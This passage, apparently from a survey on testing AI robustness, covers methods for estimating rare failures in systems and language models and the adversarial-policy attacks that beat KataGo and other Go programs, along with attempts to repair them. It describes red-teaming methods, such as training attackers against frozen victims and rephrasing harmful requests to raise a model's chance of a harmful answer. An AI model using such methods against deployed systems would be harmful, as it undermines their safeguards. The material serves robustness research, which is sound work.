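A flat prior on $p$ would give about 0.001, 25 times higher. The gap widens with longer use, because a program with a 90 percent chance of having no faults has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing. That bound also holds when an attacker chooses the inputs, since a program without faults won't fail on any of them.

But the expert needs good grounds for the 90 percent, and failure-free trials alone cannot provide them. The figure for KataGo would have to be close to zero, because KataGo cannot play perfectly.

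### KataGo's years of public use

The $3/n$ limit and the even-odds result both assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones. KataGo received inputs from a different distribution in 2022, when Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against it and found weaknesses. They knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it as a playing partner and to analyse games.

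Suppose users had played a million independent games without encountering the cyclic attack. The 95 percent upper limit on its frequency would be three in a million. That limit could be correct for the games these users play even if an attacker wins 97 percent of the time, because the attacker's games come from a different distribution.

A million would also overstate the number of independent trials, because players copy each other's openings. Nobody was systematically checking for failures, and a player who won a strange game may not have realised that the trick would work again.

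KataGo's developers also released new networks throughout this period, and a failure-free game is direct evidence only about the network that played it. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with any repair to safety-critical software. A fix can introduce a new fault and reduce reliability by any amount, so confidence in the new version has to come largely from running it for a long time.

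Public use does suggest that people who wanted a practice opponent or a second opinion on their games rarely came across these weaknesses in ordinary play.

### Finding rarer failures than ordinary sampling can

Plain sampling wastes most of its effort on inputs that the system handles well. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing inputs from a different distribution $q$, on which failures are more common, and then correcting for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in actual use, the failure rate is

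$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose one kind of input turns up once in a million cases and always causes a failure. If $q$ produces it half the time, each failure counts for only two millionths, and the average comes out at one in a million after a few hundred samples instead of several million. The difficulty is choosing $q$. To use this on KataGo, a tester would need a distribution that often led to ring-shaped groups, and so would already need some idea of where the weakness was.

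Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for failures, and looks for the most likely one instead of estimating a rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains the set-up. A simulator models the aircraft, their sensors and their pilots, and a failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The learning program chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, which decide the chance events. Among runs that end in a near collision, it tries to maximise

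$$\sum_t \log P(\text{step } t)$$

An encounter that needs one slightly unusual pilot response therefore scores better than one that needs several very rare sensor errors. The testers studied the near collisions they found in two-aircraft and three-aircraft encounters, compared ACAS X with the older system it was due to replace, and gave the results to the ACAS X developers.

This gives developers realistic failures to fix, but a search that finds nothing does not put an upper limit on the failure rate. The search also depends on a fixed distribution, because the simulator's probabilities determine which encounters count as likely. A pilot who wanted to cause a collision could behave in ways to which the simulator assigns almost no probability.

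Much of the recent work on rare failures concerns language models, because huge numbers of inputs are easy to generate for them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small model would choose a particular token, or word fragment, as its next output. They defined eight input distributions, such as random Python code or random Spanish text, in which each token was independent of the others. They first used 4.3 billion samples to measure the probabilities of the target outputs, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

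Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A second approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to numbers inside the network to estimate the chance of an extreme value. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

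Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated their probability as exactly zero, which is a dangerous error because it looks like a guarantee of safety.

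Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance, given the step before, the chance of all nine is one in a billion. The method starts with a population of internal network states, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the earlier methods on two of the three models and tied with the best of them on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. Both studies use the same fixed input distributions.

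Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask what will happen when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, take the ten highest probabilities, and extend the trend to a larger number of queries. If $p$ is the probability for one query, they work with the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The highest score to expect among $n$ queries, $Q(n)$, should then grow in a straight line with $\log n$:

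$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from the test data. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings the figure was 72 percent, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method explicitly assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

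Other methods fix the query and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model deliberately made less safe. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, its estimates matched those from plain sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. The method pauses the original model partway through its answers, copies the ones that seem to be heading towards harm, and reduces the weight of each copy to compensate. The paper proves that the estimate is correct on average whichever answers the method copies, although a poor choice makes it noisier.

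Estimates for a fixed query need no assumption about which queries people will send, but they apply only to that exact wording. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase harmful requests without trying to evade the tested model's safety training. For one request, rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28 percent.

In principle, a fixed distribution can still give a worst-case guarantee. Wu and Hilton suggest making it wide enough to include every input the system could meet. If every input has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, and the total failure probability is below $\varepsilon$, then no input can fail. But even if all of Go's roughly $10^{172}$ states were equally likely, the failure probability would have to be below about $10^{-172}$, whereas the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of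 $10^{-9}$.

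## Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

A tester who cannot check every Go position can use a learning program to search for positions where the program under test loses. The tester keeps the program under test (the victim) unchanged and trains an opponent, called an adversarial policy, only to beat it. Their games produce the positions, so the tester does not have to choose an input distribution.

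### Earlier attackers in poker, robotics and Go

Poker researchers ran tests of this kind before anyone attacked KataGo. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) examined leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game that can have over $10^{160}$ decision points. These programs solve a much smaller game in advance, which groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, they treat each real situation as the most similar one in the smaller game.

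The attacker, which Lisý and Bowling call local best response, can ask the program how it would act with any hand. Each player holds two private cards, so there are 1,326 possible hands, and the attacker starts by treating every hand compatible with its own cards as equally likely. When the program takes an action $a$ in a public situation $s$, the attacker updates the probability $\pi(h)$ of each hand $h$:

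$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}$$

Here $\sigma(s,h,a)$ is the probability that the program takes that action with that hand. The attacker then picks the action with the best expected payoff, assuming that either the program folds at once or nobody bets again.

Even this short-sighted attacker won heavily. Four programs from the computer poker competition, including the second and third of 2016, each lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to it (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). That is more than four times the 750 thousandths a player loses by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the matches between the three best programs all ended with margins below 24 thousandths. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but lost more to the attacker than Act1 did.

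Local best response depends on rules of thumb about poker that are no use in Go, so a more general method is to train the attacker by learning. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) set up the threat model that later Go work adopted, in which the attacker is another player in a shared environment. Its victims controlled simulated robots. The result left open whether a far stronger player would have similar weaknesses, because the victims were below human level and an attacker in such environments can often win by provoking small changes in the victim's actions.

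Timbers and colleagues combined learning and search. Once one player's strategy is fixed, that player becomes part of the environment, and the game becomes a single-player learning problem. The best policy in that environment is the best response to the fixed strategy. Their attacker searches a tree of moves, uses the victim's own policy to predict the victim's replies, and learns to evaluate positions from the results. A less accurate copy of the victim's policy would weaken the attack, but any wins would still be valid.

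Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90 percent of Go games against a DeepMind replica of AlphaZero when the replica played without search, and 65 percent when it searched 800 visits a move. They had to estimate the replica's strength indirectly because nobody had published a match between it and a human. By one chain of comparisons it would rank around 300th in the world at 800 visits, and by another it would be slightly stronger than Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. The KataGo network they attacked is a clearer test, because the same kind of estimate puts it over 600 rating points above the best human at only 512 visits.

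### How the attacker against KataGo learned

The project grew out of a board position that Michael Dennis, one of the paper's authors, built. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them all. Whenever white plays between two columns, black joins those two, and otherwise black joins any other pair. A person can follow this rule easily, but when KataGo plays both sides, black loses 40 percent of the time. An opponent may have no way to bring about such a position, so a more demanding test is to win from an empty board.

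Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as KataGo was trained. The main difference was that they replaced self-play with what they call victim-play, in which the attacker plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. The attacker starts with random weights, partly because the threat model rules out copying KataGo's and partly to encourage unusual strategies. Its network is small and needs about one forty-eighth as much arithmetic as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

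The attacker also searches differently. An ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which would be a poor guide to a different opponent. The attacker's search therefore alternates between two rules as it walks down the tree:

- On its own turns it picks moves by the same rule as KataGo.
- On KataGo's turns it gives the position to KataGo's network and draws a reply at random from the policy probabilities that come back.

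The attacker's search favours traps. Suppose, for example, that a move wins if KataGo plays the natural reply, which has a policy probability of 95 percent, but loses to one better reply. A conventional search would gradually concentrate on the better reply and reject the move. The attacker's search draws the natural reply 95 percent of the time, so it estimates the move's winning chance at about 95 percent.

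This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo chooses moves directly from its policy, without search. When KataGo also searches, the model underestimates its strength. Wang and colleagues built a second version of the attacker that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Most of their results use the first version.

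A randomly initialised player loses nearly every game against a strong one and learns little from the results. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point, which a player can learn even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, in which the main attacker first faced an early KataGo network with no search, then moved on to a stronger network each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, they raised that network's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move, and required a win rate of 75 percent before most of these steps.

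### The pass attack

The first successful attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, and used 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo take nearly everything else, and leaves a few stray stones in KataGo's area. KataGo then passes, and the attacker ends the game by passing too. The matches followed Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for computer Go, which score the board almost exactly as it stands. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour, so the stray stones cancel most of KataGo's territory, while the attacker's corner counts in full.

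Wang and colleagues checked that passing caused KataGo's losses. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. The network predicted an average lead of about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker's own network predicted these results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to evaluate such positions.

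Some Go players objected that this result was an artifact of the scoring rules. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones could not survive and remove them, and by that convention KataGo would have won easily. Perhaps KataGo had learned to pass when a person would.

Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under the rules set for the test games it lost. KataGo's developers had varied the rules from game to game during training and given them to the network as an input. This rule set came up at least as often as any other.

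The reply answers the objection that the rules were unfair, but the mistake still matters little in practice. It does no harm in games scored in the usual way, and a small amount of search removes it. The attacker's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used eight visits of search per move. It rose back to 88 percent when the attacker used the more compute-intensive model of KataGo's search, but dropped to 8 percent at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32.

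The team then added a rule to KataGo's code that allows a pass only when every remaining legal move lies in territory that KataGo would keep even if it passed on every turn. The patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits, so the rule weakened it only slightly. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, known as seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. Near the end of a game, leaving them alone can mean passing, which the patch forbids. Another attacker, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched program, though it lost to the original one.

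### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo, again from random weights, produced a different attacker. It doesn't rely on passing, and it beats the original program as well as the patched one. Wang and colleagues report these results, with the attacker searching 600 visits a move throughout:

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
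| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

All of these games were against the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating in 2022. KataGo's developers have since trained new networks on positions from the attack, so the figures apply to the 2022 network, not to current ones.

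Training the attacker took 2,223 V100 days, or 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and about a million games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's total. The share of computing is higher than the share of games because KataGo searched deeply in the later games. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computing, already won 94 percent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

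One game that the team's Go expert analysed shows how the attack works. KataGo plays black and searches 1,600 visits per move. The attacker plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker starts a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo.

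At move 74 the attacker starts using its supposedly dead stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones around them link up into a ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo can still save the ring with one straightforward move, which the expert thought even someone who had played for a few months might find, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker's move 189 closes the last escape, and KataGo cannot recover in the remaining 109 moves.

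In games that the attacker wins, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture and long after the ring has become impossible to save, though in some games it swings wildly first. The attacker's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

More search helps KataGo. The expert examined ten games KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions at 1,600 visits, but it chose a winning move in eight of them at 500,000 visits.

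When the attacker trained against deeper search, however, it learned to make the capture unavoidable more moves in advance. The average gap between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

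### Why the attacker is not a better Go player

The finding that amateurs can beat the attackers that defeat KataGo rests on two tests against people. In the first, Tony Wang, a co-author and Go novice, played the attackers. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass attacker by more than 250 points in both games. In the second, the team put the cyclic attacker on a public Go server for a month. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

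In these games, the attacker's search modelled its human opponents as if they were KataGo. An accurate model of each person might have improved its results, but Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have helped much, because their attackers also do badly against other versions of KataGo.

That narrowness is evidence that the attackers are not strong Go players in general. As the pass attacker's training continued, it kept beating the newest KataGo network, but its win rate against a much earlier, weaker one fell to about 22 percent. A better Go player should find the weaker network easier to beat. Attackers trained against the earlier network also did better against it than against the newest.

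### Other programs and human players

The same attacker also won some games against two programs it had never played before. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5 percent), both at settings that Wang and colleagues expected to be superhuman. In these games, its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent. Although low for an attack, these win rates are very high for a player of beginner strength.

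Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, used the method against other Go programs more successfully than the trained attacker did. He studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He builds a small group inside the program's area, lets the program surround it, encloses the surrounding ring, and makes the ring's capture certain before the program defends. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

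Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the KataGo bot on the KGS server that he also beat after giving it a nine-stone handicap. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. *Human games* records 6 wins in 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and wins over both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

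The trained attacker needed to query KataGo's network millions of times. Pelrine only needed to understand its strategy, and he could then use it against a program whose network he had never queried. This changes the threat model, because someone could find a weakness in an open-source program and use it against a closed one.

In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion AlphaGo had once beaten easily, said in a livestream that he had found a way to beat the strongest Go programs. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026), he called the method playing dumb and said that if a person plays messy moves, the program follows along, and the person can win even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known of the flaw then.

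These are Ke's own statements, and the report describes no game in which he did it. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess about a game that never took place. His account of the method's origin, that researchers first used a weak program to beat strong ones, fits the work on KataGo, as does the nine-stone figure. But messy play alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues tried simple scripted attackers, including one that made random legal moves and one that worked inwards from the edge. The edge player won 45 percent of its games as white against KataGo without search, but none of the scripts worked well once KataGo used even four visits of search per move.

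### Whether the programs still count as superhuman

Pelrine's wins started an argument about the word "superhuman". The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, published in February 2023, argues that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the source of the knowledge does not matter. A chess player who uses a computer to study an opponent's games and finds a winning line still wins the game. Nobody can memorise replies to every position, so a person who uses the cyclic attack must learn a general strategy and apply it at the board.

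Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people were carrying out a plan found by a KataGo-style training run, which used 7 to 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own. The same reader thought that if someone could query a simulated Magnus Carlsen millions of times and train a program to find his weak spot, it would be unclear whether the person or the program had beaten him. The reader had also suggested that only KataGo had the flaw, but withdrew this after the paper's team described the results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

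The essay's author had a good answer to the Carlsen comparison. Carlsen surely has weaknesses, but only another elite player would be likely to exploit them, whereas a beginner-level program can exploit KataGo's. The author also conceded that if a meaningless sequence of moves made Carlsen start playing at random, using it would not really count as beating him at chess.

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts but differ over which games should count. KataGo was far ahead of everyone who played ordinary Go, and even in 2026 Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone start to win his series. But the same kind of program lost 14 of 15 games to an amateur who knew the attack. Morris and colleagues' definition of superhuman doesn't specify which of these results should count. Results against ordinary play are relevant to a teacher who wants good analysis of normal games, while someone betting on KataGo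 against all comers must consider the attack, because anyone can learn it.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated in the comments on the essay that large rings not already safe occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. The weakness therefore had almost no effect on KataGo's ordinary results until people started creating rings on purpose.

### What successful and failed attacks prove

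A successful attack puts a number on exploitability. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and suppose the attacker takes each colour half the time. Under perfect play the same colour would always win, so two perfect players would break even and $v^*$ would be zero. An attacker with win rate $p$ then gives

$$E(\pi) \ge p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

At 4,096 visits, the 97.3 percent win rate gives a lower bound of about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Allowing for chance in the 1,000 games reduces the bound to about 0.92. At ten million visits the estimate is 0.44, but it comes from only 50 games, and the same allowance reduces the bound to about 0.15 at best.

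The attacker's results against KataGo at ten million visits give only a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, so they can't show that KataGo is less exploitable at that setting. The attacker never trained against more than 131,072 visits, and its search modeled KataGo as playing without search. An attacker with a better model of the deeper search might win more. In one set of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the attacker lost nine, and in five of those it had a winning position and then made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, in three of them with only 100 simulated visits.

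Failed attacks are much harder to interpret than successful ones. The pass attacker's 1,000 straight losses to the patched KataGo did not show that the program was safe, because the next attacker won every game against the same program playing without search. After about 220 million training steps, this second attacker was beating KataGo without search but won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It struggled against search until nearly 500 million steps, but by 545 million it was winning 95.7 percent of games. A team with a smaller budget might have stopped early and reported that search protected KataGo.

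A search for weaknesses in a poker program can miss one that certainly exists. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that kept full information about the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. When an attacker called local best response was limited to those same sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An exact calculation showed that a perfect opponent under the same restriction would have won 90 thousandths per hand. With a wider choice of bets, local best response won 2,403 thousandths per hand.

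How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that the program has a weakness of the kind the search is looking for, and $s$ the chance that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

If $q$ is 90 percent and the search has a 50 percent chance of success, a failed search lowers the probability only to 82 percent. If the search has a 95 percent chance of success, a failed search lowers the probability to 31 percent.

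Nobody knows $s$ for KataGo, but testers can roughly estimate it by running a search against a player whose weakness they already know. Lisý and Bowling did this with a poker player that always calls, which loses about 50 big blinds a hand to perfect play. Their search, local best response, won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start, 49 when it had to wait until the third round of betting, and nothing when it could only call or fold.

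## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Wang and colleagues fixed KataGo's passing mistake by adding a rule to its code, but a rule that recognises every endangered ring would be much harder to write. KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed the training instead. Ordinary self-play rarely produces large rings at risk of capture, so the network had few chances to learn about them. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo played both sides and learned from the results as usual. Wu later added more ring positions found by online players, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

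Wu had already used special starting positions to correct other errors, including KataGo's mistakes in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening.

*Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the original attacker lost 94.1 percent of 2,000 games to KataGo's May 2023 network, even though that network played without search. After 168 million more training steps against the new network, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, though with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent. The attacker still used a ring, but had moved it from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

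In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, published at AAAI 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then examined whether any straightforward repair would last. They attacked KataGo's later networks, ran nine rounds of attack and defence of their own, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. In each case they trained new attackers against the finished defence.

### What would count as a repair

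Nobody expects a Go program to play perfectly, so Tseng and colleagues offer three definitions of a robust one.

Human robustness concerns mistakes that a person would not make. In a hypothetical test, an observer who knows where the program will go wrong asks a person of ordinary skill to take over some of its moves. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses when the person takes over because the person can't reasonably be expected to predict the program's mistakes. The word "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to stop an attacker from using those stones later.

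Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program $\pi$ and a level $p$, it is

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{T}\,\{\,\mathrm{cost}(T) : \text{the attacker from } T \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

where $T$ ranges over ways of training an attacker that uses no more computing per move than $\pi$. When $p$ is one half, the cost can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because a second copy of $\pi$ would win half the games. Any successful attack gives an upper limit on $C_p$, since somebody may later find a cheaper one.

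Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the program's improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If a program needs far more extra search to beat a weak attacker than to beat its copy, search corrects the mistake the attacker exploits poorly.

None of the repaired programs met the human standard. An amateur can almost always save the ring by capturing the attacker's group inside it first. The programs also needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat themselves, although extra search worked well against some of the other attackers.

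### New attacks on KataGo's retrained networks

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its December network was superhuman with as few as 64 visits. They took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against a series of newer KataGo networks for another 1,098 V100 GPU-days. The retrained attacker won 65 percent of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. Its stones inside the ring formed nearly the same shape every time, whereas the original attacker's had varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training on ring positions had left fewer ways to attack it.

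They also trained an attacker from a much earlier starting point, before the original attacker had discovered rings, hoping to find something new. It found what they call the gift attack, which depends on two rules of Go. A group of stones is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes. The superko rule forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position.

The attacker leaves a group that should die inside KataGo's territory. KataGo then places two stones where the attacker can capture them, which gains KataGo nothing. After the capture, KataGo needs to take one stone back to prevent the group from making a second eye, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker completes the eye and the group lives.

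The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6 percent as much compute as training KataGo. The mistake is surprising because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves those rules forbid. The gift would be pointless even without the rule. Deeper search corrects the mistake, and the attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits.

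In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker further, against the May 2024 network, for 293 GPU-days. The new version built a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training, which by then required a lot of compute because the victim was searching so deeply.

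People could still use these attacks. Kellin Pelrine, the expert who had beaten earlier programs with the original cyclic attack, studied the new attackers' games and played the December 2023 network without computer help. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes how his results varied:

- He beat the network with a gift attack when it used a single visit per move, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.
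- Copying the ring attack trained against this network took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He succeeded by making his last threat to the ring look like an ordinary attempt to capture other stones.
- With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

The retraining had therefore made one form of the attack much harder for a person to carry out, while a simpler form still worked.

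### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's retraining used a tiny share of games and relied on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and used a larger share of games. They started with the 2022 network and its original attacker. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the network on a mixture of games, 82 percent against itself and 18 percent against the latest attacker. They then froze the network and trained the attacker against it.

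In each round, the defender soon won more than 95 percent of games against the latest attacker when it searched with 256 visits, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. However, it rarely reached 100 percent, even though its opponents played very badly by normal standards.

The ninth attacker, trained against the finished defender, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. It also beat every earlier version of the defender. Against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, it won 36 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

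All nine attackers used rings, but they differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. One attacker built a very large inner group, others built a small one, and the last made a diamond that the defender surrounded with a square. The program had to learn these variations one at a time, whereas, according to Tseng and colleagues, a person who knew how to beat one attacker would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

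The ninth attacker had built on the previous eight, an advantage that an outsider would not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a separate attacker that never saw the intermediate versions of the defender. It started from the same early version as the gift attacker, but it too discovered a ring. It leads the defender to link the ring with bamboo joints, pairs of stones that face each other across a gap. These links are normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The attacker threatens to cut a joint just when the ring is running out of free points. The defender connects, which fills the ring's last free point, and loses the whole ring.

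This attacker, after using less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender, won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. Another new attacker, which began its games by passing several times, won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. Both attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the defender's 512, but the extra search did not explain their success, since they still won some games with no search.

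Nine rounds did protect the program against new attackers when it searched deeply. The ninth attacker still found weaknesses at those depths, and the new attackers' failure to find them may be partly due to their starting points. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether more training would have let the new attackers succeed, because the original attacker had made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

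The defence also lowered the program's playing strength. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo network won 66 percent of games against the nine-round version, a difference of roughly 100 rating points. The defended program was still clearly superhuman.

### Changing the network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to rings all used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross a large ring. Wu had suggested that this might cause the weakness. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, can combine information from the whole board in a single layer.

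Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, to play Go from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it played just below the best human level at 32,768 visits and above that level at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it misplayed the Flying Dagger, the opening KataGo had needed special training positions to learn. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, and their program had the same kind of weakness.

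The original attacker won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had never played it before. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78 percent with the transformer searching 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at that setting, and found this the easiest of his wins against the defended programs.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, where it should have coped better if the problem was that 16 layers were too few to process a whole board. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11×11 board that black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer gave white a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for white fell to 1.7 percent. It evaluated the original position correctly at 2,048 visits.

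For comparison, they trained a small convolutional network in the same way. As training continued, both networks became stronger at ordinary Go but lost more often to the original attacker. The transformer may have been slightly less vulnerable than the convolutional network at equal strength. These results come from only two training runs, but they are evidence against the hope that more self-play alone would eventually remove the weakness.

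Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a mixture of the two designs. Their network, ResTNet, has seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, arranged so that it processes local patterns before combining information from across the board. They trained ResTNet and a purely convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players.

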